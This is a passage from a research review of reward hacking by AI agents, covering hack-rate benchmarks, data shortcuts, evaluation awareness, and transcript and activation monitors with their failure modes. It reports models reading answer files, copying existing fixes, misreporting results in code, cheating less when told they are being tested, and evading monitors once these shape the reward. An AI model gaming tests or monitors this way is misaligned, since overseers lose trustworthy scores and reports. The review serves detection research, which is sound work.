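The two rates count different things. A trajectory here is a series of $N$ games in which the agent remembers the earlier ones; in the main test $N$ is 3, and each model played five trajectories per game. Let $H_n$ be 1 if the agent triggers any hack in game $n$, and $W_n$ be 1 if it wins that game. Then

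$$\text{hack rate}=\Pr\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\ge1\Big),\qquad \text{hack-free win rate}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Pr(W_n=1\mid H_n=0).$$

A trajectory counts as hacked if the agent hacks any of its three games, so the hack rate is higher than the share of games hacked. An agent that hacked each game independently 10% of the time would have a hack rate of $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%.

The hack-free win rate is meant to measure honest skill, but it can overstate the skill of an agent that hacks when it is losing. Suppose an agent would honestly win five of ten games and hacks in four of the other five. It wins five of the six games without hacks, so its hack-free win rate is 83%, although it can honestly win only half of all games.

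The averages also obscure large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited its opponent's prompt in 31.4% of trajectories, and no other model did so in more than 5.7%. Without Gemini, the average would fall from 3.8% to 1.3%. The samples are also small, with about 25 trajectories per model for the logical bugs.

#### Difficulty and repetition

Five of the models also played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily as the puzzle became harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on impossible tasks made from easier originals. These results are compatible because difficulty affects the two kinds of task differently. Reading an answer file takes the same effort however hard the puzzle is, so a harder puzzle makes only honest solving less attractive. An impossible task has no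 honest solution at any level, so difficulty mainly affects the hack, since an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat.

In another experiment, three models each played 20 trajectories of ten Wordle games with the answer in a hidden file. The first hack often came only after several games, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* treats this as evidence of deliberate exploitation. That is plausible, but a simpler cause also contributes. After the first hack, the agent's memory contains the file's location, so repeating the hack takes one command instead of a search.

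#### Curiosity or cheating

The wrapper records with certainty that the agent opened a file, but not why. In the main test, the instructions told agents to follow the rules of the game and did not forbid reading other files. An agent that explores its surroundings may open the answer file out of curiosity, and a weak agent may put a large disk on a small one by mistake. In some of the written reasoning, models acknowledge the rules and then dismiss the honest approach, which suggests intent. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rates of all five models tested but did not eliminate hacking, so the unclear rules explain only some of the recorded hacks.

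### Shortcuts in the data

An agent may also exploit a pattern in data it is allowed to read, which leaves no forbidden action to log. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants such patterns in three machine-learning tasks. The agent gets training data and a public test set, and repeatedly edits a program to improve its score on the public set. The researchers then score the program on a hidden test set with the pattern removed.

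In the first task, the rows come from entities, such as users or devices, and the number to predict is

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

The 50 features $x$ account for 40% of the variance in the target, an offset $b_e$ specific to each entity accounts for another 40%, and noise accounts for the remaining 20%. The features carry no information about the offset, so a program that uses only them leaves at least 60% of the variance unexplained. But each entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training data. A program that also averages the targets in those rows can estimate the offset and leave about 25% unexplained. The hidden set contains new entities, so the averages don't help there.

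In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same target. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so the expected accuracy of a program that doesn't cheat is at most 50% on new data.

Seven agents completed 1,258 runs. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run with access to the hidden scores and, on average, classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

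| Task | Runs judged as hacking | Agreement between judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared entities | 82.5% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies | 72.5% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Coin-flip labels | 16.3% | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All | 57.1% | 93.6% | 0.87 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the coin-flip task, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other flagged 21.0%. Judges who flagged runs at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time, so the observed agreement of 86.4% gives a kappa of only about 0.5.

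The hidden scores support the labels. On the first two tasks, the median rise in prediction error from the public to the hidden set was 1.005 for runs judged as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw these scores, so the match shows that they applied the definition consistently but does not independently test it. A small gap is normal, since about 70% of the runs judged clean did at least slightly worse on the hidden set.

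#### Hacks that the submitted program does not show

Both judges found hacking in 41 runs of the coin-flip task, and in all 41 the evidence was in the history of the run and not directly visible in the final code. For example, the public test set in the smallest version of the task has 20 rows. If an agent tries 20 unrelated classifiers that each guess at random, the best will get about 70% of the rows right. Its code looks like any other classifier, and only the record of the 19 discarded attempts explains the score. In the median run, the steps the judges cited covered about half of the run, so a reviewer who sampled a few steps could easily miss the problem.

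Whether this is hacking is debatable. The agent's instructions were to keep trying ideas and to keep whatever raised the public score. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count ordinary optimisation that ends up fitting the wrong measure as hacking. That is a reasonable definition of a bad result, but it is little help in judging intent. A similar objection applies to the entity averages. When customers return, a forecaster ought to use each customer's history, and the sample log in the agent's instructions listed a group average as an experiment.

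Half of the runs therefore provide a cleaner measure, because their instructions ruled out gains that depended on leaks, duplicates or shared entities. The hacking rate in these runs was 54.0%, compared with 60.2% in the runs without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, as its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

People checked few of the judges' verdicts. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 runs. Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult runs, so the judges' overall accuracy is probably higher. Still, this design gives less certainty than the other two, because the hidden score establishes that a gain was not real, but deciding how the agent obtained it takes judgment.

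### A tendency to hack and a detected hack

All three designs measure an agent's tendency to hack when a known exploit is available. They don't identify the hacks in its other work, and that tendency is not enough to estimate how many there are.

Suppose two agents each pass 85 of 100 ordinary tasks and hack half of a set of impossible ones. The first always tries an honest solution, which works on 70 of the ordinary tasks, and then hacks half of the remaining 30, so 15 of its passes are hacks. The second tosses a coin before each task to decide whether to hack it. It hacks 50 of the ordinary tasks straight away and tries the other 50 honestly, solving 35, so 50 of its passes are hacks. The agents have the same pass rate on ordinary tasks and the same hack rate on impossible ones, so neither measurement can distinguish them, although hacks make up 18% of the first agent's passes on ordinary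 tasks and 59% of the second's.

A low rate can also mean that an agent did very little. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%.

Nor does a tendency measured in one setting carry over reliably to another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's prompt in 60% of trajectories but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. With o3 it was the other way round, at 0% and 29.1%. Four models appear in both the text games and the machine-learning tasks:

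| Model | Text games, average hack rate | Machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a better record than Kimi K2.5 in the games, but it had the highest hacking rate of the four models on the machine-learning tasks. The sizes of the rates aren't comparable because the two tests count different acts, but the models' ranking also changes between the tests.

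### Impossible tasks in system cards

AI companies publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2025) reported results from a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected the figures. Zhong and colleagues note that the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, did not disclose how Anthropic built or scored its impossible tasks.

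The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers impossible programming problems and impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. *Reward Hacking*, a page from an online summary of the card, gives these hacking rates:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
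| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row and responded more to being told not to hack. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer-use tasks when told not to, which may be chance, or the instruction may have drawn its attention to the possibility of hacking. The programming figures are consistent with as few as 40 attempts per condition, in which case 45.0% and 37.5% differ by three attempts.

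Anthropic still uses these tests. The card for its November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on impossible tasks, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Exploits that nobody planted

A wrapper or an altered test records only the exploits its designer thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* assumes that the original game is free of bugs, because a win through an unknown bug would count as honest and raise the agent's hack-free win rate.

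Large benchmarks often contain exploits that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts of agents attempting Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up a published solution online, and one in which o3 had. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a much larger problem on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Jain's company, Cursor, built an agent to audit runs and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing repair in 63% of its successful runs instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply after Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access. Because these tasks weren't designed to catch cheating, NIST and Cursor had to review what the agents had done to find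 it.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may leave a planted exploit alone if it detects signs of a test. A file of answers next to a puzzle is unusual enough that it can be such a sign.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task with a planted shortcut. One added line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task and one wording, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a drop of 27 points is large, and a model that behaves this way when told about a test may do the same when it guesses.

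Anthropic has its own evidence that the model notices tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards) as reporting that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how much or in which direction the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot adjust the other results for this effect.

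This makes falling hack rates hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Training may have made these models more honest or better at recognising a test, and the number of planted exploits they use would fall in either case.

Comparing planted exploits with unplanted ones can help separate the two explanations. On a benchmark of tasks with planted shortcuts that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. peralice at first took some of the flagged runs for grading errors because the model had described a legitimate solution, but the code used different numbers from the ones it had reported. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming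 task whose scoring had a known weakness that nobody had planted. The model exploited it, doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured.

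## Judging from transcripts and internal activations

Most of the exploits that agents find in ordinary work were not planted by anyone, so a team has to search the records of its runs for them. Most monitors used for this are language models that read the transcript, which lists what the agent saw, wrote and did. Others read activations, the internal numbers that a model's network computes as it writes.

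A language model used as a monitor has general knowledge that the training record lacks, which is often enough to rule out absurd labellings. This approach assumes that the model understands the task well enough and that the transcript contains the evidence it needs.

### Accuracy across six datasets

*RH-Detect* tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six public datasets. Each case was a task and one response, which could be a long series of tool calls. The models had no extra training and no information about the grader beyond what the transcript showed. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest pooled AUROC, 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano the lowest, 0.817. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93% of cases correctly and flagged 2% of those without reward hacking.

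Accuracy was lower on two datasets of long runs with tools, MALT and Patronus TRACE. MALT comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Patronus TRACE dataset is unrelated to the TRACE score for early answers. The table leaves out a sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which its provider withdrew before the MALT test.

| Model | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and Patronus TRACE | Difference in points |
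|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 |

Tool use may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling. People checked the labels in MALT and Patronus TRACE. Two of the other datasets supply 73% of the cases, and in both, a model wrote the hacks on request. A language model checked the labels in one of these, and nobody checked them in the other. Hacks written on request are probably more blatant than those an agent finds for itself. The hacks in Patronus TRACE were also written on request, but the request was for subtle ones.

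The true gap may be larger than the table shows. *RH-Detect* left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of MALT's 572 runs and nothing from the other datasets. One way to handle long transcripts is to have a model copy out the suspicious passages and then judge only those. On a sample of 800 cases, this lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.958. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for Qwen, the AUROC fell to 0.879.

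Extra training gave only a modest average improvement on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks with an exploitable measure of success, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training and test cases came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. Much of what the monitor learned was therefore specific to the datasets it had seen, so the held-out results are the better guide for a team facing a new kind of hack.

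### One run at a time or several together

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced the Patronus TRACE dataset. It has 517 transcripts of coding agents, 268 of which contain hacks, spanning 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the transcripts, including the user messages and tool outputs. Three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth of the original set.

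The researchers showed monitors either a single run or a group of up to ten. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single runs and 63% in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean runs, not the share of hacks caught. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. On this dataset, a monitor with no false alarms would score 45% by catching one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about one in three.

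Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern. Every run it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the other hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it judged runs in groups of ten. Comparison may therefore help partly by making an overcautious monitor flag more runs. Overcaution may also explain why cheaper models did so much better in *RH-Detect*, where the monitor gave a probability and the researchers set the threshold.

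Deshpande and colleagues also measured whether monitors named the right kind of hack. Monitors did much better with groups of five runs than with single runs, but groups of ten brought little further gain. They also improved as the share of clean runs in the group rose from 25% to 90%, so a monitor that compares runs does worst when most of them contain hacks. Density maps that compare groups of agents have the same weakness.

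Monitors often missed hacks because the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut. They also tended to dismiss empty or hard-coded solutions as poor engineering. Some of these verdicts are defensible, since an agent doesn't deceive a user who agrees to a shortcut it has explained. The monitors were good at recognising edited tests but much worse at recognising misuse of leaked information or tools, where the same action may be innocent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same difficulty when it judged the command that reads a project's Git history to be acceptable.

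### How much the written reasoning matters

Agents often write down what they are about to do, and a monitor can easily detect hacking when it reads a plan to fake the test results. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much monitors depend on such plans. They instructed three leading models to look for ways past the tests on 1,860 command-line tasks, and confirmed that this worked on 331 of them. A language model labelled the runs and people checked some of the labels, which gave 3,632 hacked runs.

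GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of each hacked run. It caught 82% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate when it saw the agent's full commentary, 62% when another model had reworded the commentary to avoid mentioning hacking, and 44% when it saw only commands and their output. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.968 to 0.947 and then 0.917. The clean runs kept their commentary in all three comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would detect hacks if no run had commentary.

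Belenky and colleagues trained their small classifier, a network of 14 million parameters, on the same collection. It maps each run to a point in space so that hacked and clean runs lie far apart. They trained it on a laptop and estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as a large language model. The table compares it with other monitors.

| Monitor | AUROC with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning |
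|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.947 | 0.621 |
| Small classifier, retrained without reasoning | – | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4, on *Terminal Wrench* | 0.968 | 0.917 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, on *RH-Detect* | 0.977 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5 Nano, on *RH-Detect* | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, on *RH-Detect* | 0.779 | 0.849 |

The small classifier's score fell to 0.621 because it had less information and because it had never seen that kind of input. Retraining removes the second cause but recovers less than half of the drop. The retrained classifier still caught only 23% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. The hacks it caught tended to include commands for inspecting the tests, while those it missed looked like ordinary file browsing.

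Qwen3.5-4B did better without the reasoning, perhaps because the extra text misled or distracted it. The effects in *RH-Detect* may also be small because many of its responses had no marked reasoning to remove.

A monitor that responds to talk of hacking will also flag agents that talk about it but do nothing wrong. Belenky and colleagues looked at runs in which agents had instructions to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. GPT-5.4 gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for agents without such instructions. About half of the runs with hacking instructions earned no reward, so some may be failed hacks, but the other half were legitimate solutions.

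The small classifier can also make the opposite error. When the researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning from 30 hacked runs in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, the classifier missed seven hacks it had previously caught.

### When hacks are rare

About half the cases in most of these tests are hacks, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use. If a fraction $b$ of runs contain hacks, the share of alarms that are correct is

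$$\frac{b\cdot\text{TPR}}{b\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-b)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. For the small classifier these are 83% and 5%, so at $b=1\%$ the share is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.83}{0.01\times0.83+0.99\times0.05}\approx0.14,$$

so about one alarm in seven is correct. The other monitors in the table come from different test sets, so the rows are not a ranking. The figure of 89% for Gemini follows from its accuracy and false-positive rate.

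| Monitor | Hacks caught | Clean runs flagged | Correct alarms if half of runs are hacks | Correct alarms if 1% are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 83% | 5% | 94% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4, no commentary on hacked runs | 44% | 5% | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89% | 2.2% | 98% | 29% |

A monitor can save a reviewer a great deal of work even if most of its alarms are false. In 1,000 runs with ten hacks, the small classifier would flag about 58 runs, and a reviewer who read those would find eight of the ten hacks. But if a team automatically discarded or penalised every flagged run, about six in seven of those would be runs with no hack.

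For half of the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Confirming a rate that low would take a lot of data, since it amounts to only two false alarms on the 249 clean runs in the Patronus TRACE dataset. Setting the threshold also requires runs that the team knows are clean and that resemble the runs it will monitor.

### When the transcript is not enough

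Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result in *BenchShield*. They gave Claude Opus 5 the task, the agent's transcript and the final outcome, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three judgments per run, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. They describe the sample as 40 runs from 26 tasks, although these percentages would fit 40 hacked and 40 clean runs better.

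Claude Opus 5 flagged clean runs more often than hacked ones, so it did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. A lack of evidence can reduce a monitor to guessing, but it doesn't explain a result worse than that. Either the model applied a different definition of hacking from the labellers', or the chosen hacked runs tended to look clean and the clean ones hacked, and there are reasons to suspect both.

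#### Who decided what counts

In the Patronus TRACE dataset, the reviewers read the same text that the monitors later received, so the transcript contains everything the label depends on. The labels in *BenchShield* also draw on information outside the transcript, because the three annotators who reviewed each run could consult the grader's code, its output and the task configuration.

Studies also differ in what they count as reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues relabelled every run because benchmarks use different labels for failed attempts, minor rule-breaking, and exploits that an agent abandons before solving the task honestly. Their system counts an attempt to cross a forbidden boundary as a violation even if it gains nothing. In one run, an agent could not write to the protected folder that held the graded answers, so it used the service that manages its container to put a file there.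 The grader rejected the file and gave a score of zero, but the run still counts as a violation. *Terminal Wrench* counts a run as a hack only if it earned the reward.

#### Which runs were in the test

The transcript test is part of a larger experiment on 60 tasks. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where examining the files beforehand could not determine whether the agent had used a weakness, which excluded the easiest cases. They also took honest and hacked runs from the same tasks, so that a monitor could not score well by learning which tasks are vulnerable.

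The honest runs may have looked suspicious. In the larger experiment, some honest runs executed the task's reference solution, and others came from agents given hints based on it. An agent that produces a finished solution without working it out looks much like one that has found the answer key. If the sample included such runs, they would help explain the false alarms.

#### What the transcript leaves out

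A transcript shows what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected its score. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It edited a stored copy of earlier build results, then abandoned the idea, and the edit never reached the grader. It also added a setting to its submission that switched off Lean's final check of the proof, so an invalid proof earned full marks. Both edits appear in the transcript, but to tell which one affected the score, a monitor needs to know which files the grader takes from the agent.

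The full BenchShield system records evidence during each run, including what the agent could see, what it changed, which files went to the grader and where the score came from. Six language models then each examine part of the evidence. The system gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, its accuracy is 84%. It cleared none of the 60 runs in which an agent followed a known exploit, but it found too little evidence to decide on eight, and on two it reported only that the task had a weakness.

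The gap between 36% and 96% overstates what the extra evidence contributes, because the two figures come from different sets of runs and the full system also has several models with specialised instructions. The 36% figure is also a poor estimate for transcripts in general. The better monitors in *RH-Detect* were right about 80% of the time on tool-using runs where people had checked the labels and the text contained most of the evidence. They would probably do worse where the verdict depends on a grader they cannot see.

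Hacks written or elicited for a dataset may also occur at different points in a run than unprompted hacks. Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's score. Over half of the total effect came from the first fifth of the run, but those agents had instructions to hack from the start. In the *BenchShield* collection, which includes hacks that nobody asked for, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%. A monitor trained on elicited hacks could learn to give too much weight to the early part of a run.

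### Reading activations

An activation monitor doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to write. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If $h_t$ is the list of activations in one layer of the network as the model writes token $t$, the probe calculates

$$s_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A still simpler method, difference of means, sets $w$ to the average activation on hacks minus the average on clean text. These calculations are cheap enough to run on every token, so a monitor can raise an alarm before the model finishes. They do require access to the network, which customers of a closed model lack.

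They also need examples of hacking to train on, which a team still looking for its first hack doesn't have. Researchers have found ways around this, and the method they choose determines what the monitor learns to detect.

#### Labels from the model's training

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled activations by the model that produced them. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary instructions and answers, and the other from School of Reward Hacks. The monitor broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, and a linear classifier learned to tell the two versions apart. To score a response, it averaged the classifier's output over the response's tokens and several layers:

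$$P(\text{hack})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}p_{t,\ell}.$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the set of layers, $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens, and $p_{t,\ell}$ is the classifier's output for token $t$ in layer $\ell$.

They tested the monitor on model versions it had not been trained on, in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the fine-tuning data came from School of Reward Hacks. The monitor's average score rose with this percentage, though for Qwen it levelled off. Using GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as the reference, the monitor's F1 scores on these versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

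The activations are labeled by the model that produced them, so those from an honest answer by the version trained to hack are still labeled "hack". The classifier can therefore succeed by detecting any lasting effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change of style. This could explain why its F1 score for Qwen was only 0.78 on the version trained entirely on hacks, even though it was trained on that version's activations, but 0.86 or more on the mixtures. GPT-4o's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because GPT-4o reads only the answer.

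Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the timing of the signal differed between models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's scores started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A rule such as "stop the run if the first 100 tokens look suspicious" would therefore work for Llama but not for Qwen.

#### Labels from invented text

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared their monitor before the model had learned to hack. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that hardly ever hacked on a set of programming problems. Another language model wrote three kinds of example: a solution that uses an exploit, one that mentions an exploit but rejects it and solves the problem honestly, and one that never mentions an exploit. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B on these texts and recorded its activations.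 The second kind of example trains the monitor to distinguish using an exploit from mentioning one.

Their method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), uses the history of activations as well as the current ones. A small network compresses everything up to token $t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$. Training asks it to do two things at once, which in simplified form gives the loss

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t}\lVert T(z_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert_1}_{\text{predict the next state}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{t}\text{error}(s_t,y_t)}_{\text{recognise hacking}}.$$

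$T$ is a second small network that predicts the next state from the current one. $\mathcal T$ is now the set of positions that have a next token, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of labelled tokens. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a passage that adopts or carries out an exploit. The suspicion score $s_t$ comes from the first number in $z_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the labels.

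The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the model, which had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. On 553 of its responses, RET separated hacking tokens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.995, higher than a linear probe or difference of means trained on the same text. It flagged a whole response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught every response labelled as a hack and also flagged 14 labelled as clean. Ten of those 14 contained passages related to hacking. In one, the model had decided on an exploit but stopped before writing any code.

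This is strong evidence that a monitor can keep working after the model changes substantially, but the test leaves out some difficult tokens. Responses were labelled as hacks using fixed rules for known exploits, and a language model marked the passages where the model committed to a hack. The AUROC excludes passages where the model only considers hacking, as well as marked passages in responses labelled as clean. The method also requires someone to anticipate an exploit well enough to describe it. Here the model's instructions listed the grader's weaknesses and prohibited exploiting them, so the writer of the examples knew what to depict.

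Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a version of RET without labels. They clustered its states, and another language model named the clusters by reading sample passages. On average, the states began to move towards clusters associated with hacking before the first token labelled as a hack. A reviewer could use these clusters to find where a run went wrong, but would still have to read the text to decide whether a cluster represents hacking.

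### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

A team with a good monitor may want to use it in training by reducing the reward whenever the monitor flags something. The verifier and monitor together then form a new proxy. A hack that gets past both still earns the full reward, so training favours the hacks that the monitor misses. The impossibility results apply again, with "accepted by the verifier" replaced by "accepted by the verifier and not flagged".

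Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B in three environments with known loopholes. In the programming environment, they found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once its verdict affected the reward. Language-model judges and activation probes became less reliable as the model adapted to them.

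Artificial monitors, made by randomly reversing some of the correct labels, suppressed hacking at least as well as these monitors at similar initial accuracy, and usually better. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it gains nothing by changing how it hacks. A real monitor reliably misses some kinds of hack, and even a rare kind can become dominant during training. An AUROC measured on a fixed test set does not reveal this risk, because it depends on how many errors the monitor makes, not on how easily the model can find them during training.

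The damage can be avoided. In some cases, Wong and colleagues reduced hacking to its level before training by carefully designing the monitor and the penalty, although stronger signals from the monitor also increased the model's incentive to evade it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used RET to guide training and kept hacking near zero, even when training ran for twice the original number of steps.

Once a monitor is part of the reward, fewer alarms may mean that the model is hacking less or that the monitor is missing more hacks. A second monitor that isn't used in training can help distinguish the two, provided it doesn't miss the same kinds of hacks.

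## Adding a small amount of ground truth through audits

Verifiers and monitors estimate whether a response is correct. A team can also get a few labels that it has better reason to trust, for example by having an expert work through a sample of accepted responses. A few hundred audits can bound the share of accepted responses that are hacked, which the reward record cannot do.

### Sampling accepted responses

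Suppose an auditor checks 300 accepted responses chosen at random and finds no errors. If a fraction $q$ of all accepted responses are errors, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-q)^{300}$. The largest $q$ for which this chance is still 5% is

$$q=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hacked share is below about 1%. With $n$ audits the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits.

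Random audits are good at exposing exploits that a model uses often, but they can miss rare ones. If 40% of accepted responses are hacks, ten audits will find at least one 99% of the time. If 0.1% are hacks, a sample of 300 will contain none 74% of the time. A 1% limit on the error rate also allows 1,000 errors among 100,000 accepted responses, and the audit doesn't show where the errors are.

The calculation requires independent draws. Suppose an exploit works on 2% of prompts. An audit of 300 responses to 300 different prompts would almost certainly include at least one of those prompts, but an audit of ten responses to each of 30 prompts would include none of them 55% of the time. The limit also applies only to the version of the model that produced the sample, since further training can change the share of responses that are hacked.

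### Auditors who make mistakes

If an auditor recognises only a fraction $s$ of errors, clean audits put an upper limit on $qs$ rather than on the hacked share $q$. 300 clean audits put $q$ below 2% if $s$ is one half, but they give no limit on $q$ if $s$ is unknown. A team can estimate $s$ by adding known errors to the sample, but the estimate may not hold for other types of error.

False alarms complicate the arithmetic further. If the auditor wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of correct responses, the expected share of flagged responses is $sq+f(1-q)$, so

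$$q=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{s-f}.$$

According to *EvilGenie*, METR measured a miss rate of 16.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.6% for automated detection of reward hacking in its study of GPT-5. An auditor with those error rates would flag about 14 of 300 responses that contained no hacks. If it flagged 20 of 300, correcting for the error rates would give an estimated hacked share of 2.6%, but 20 flags could occur by chance even if none of the responses were hacked.

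### Audits of suspicious cases

Auditors who sample at random spend most of their effort on correct responses, so teams often audit the responses that a monitor rates most suspicious. This finds more hacks per hour, but it doesn't show how many remain. If 120 of the 200 most suspicious responses are hacks, the rest of the data might contain no hacks or thousands of them.

Random audits of unflagged responses let a team estimate the total number of hacks, provided it knows each response's chance of selection. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 accepted responses. The team audits all 200 and finds 120 hacks, then audits 300 of the other 9,800 at random and finds three. Each of those three represents about 33 responses, so the estimate is 98 unflagged hacks and 218 in total, or 2.2%. The estimate of unflagged hacks is imprecise because it is based on only three cases, and its 95% range runs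 from about 20 to 280.

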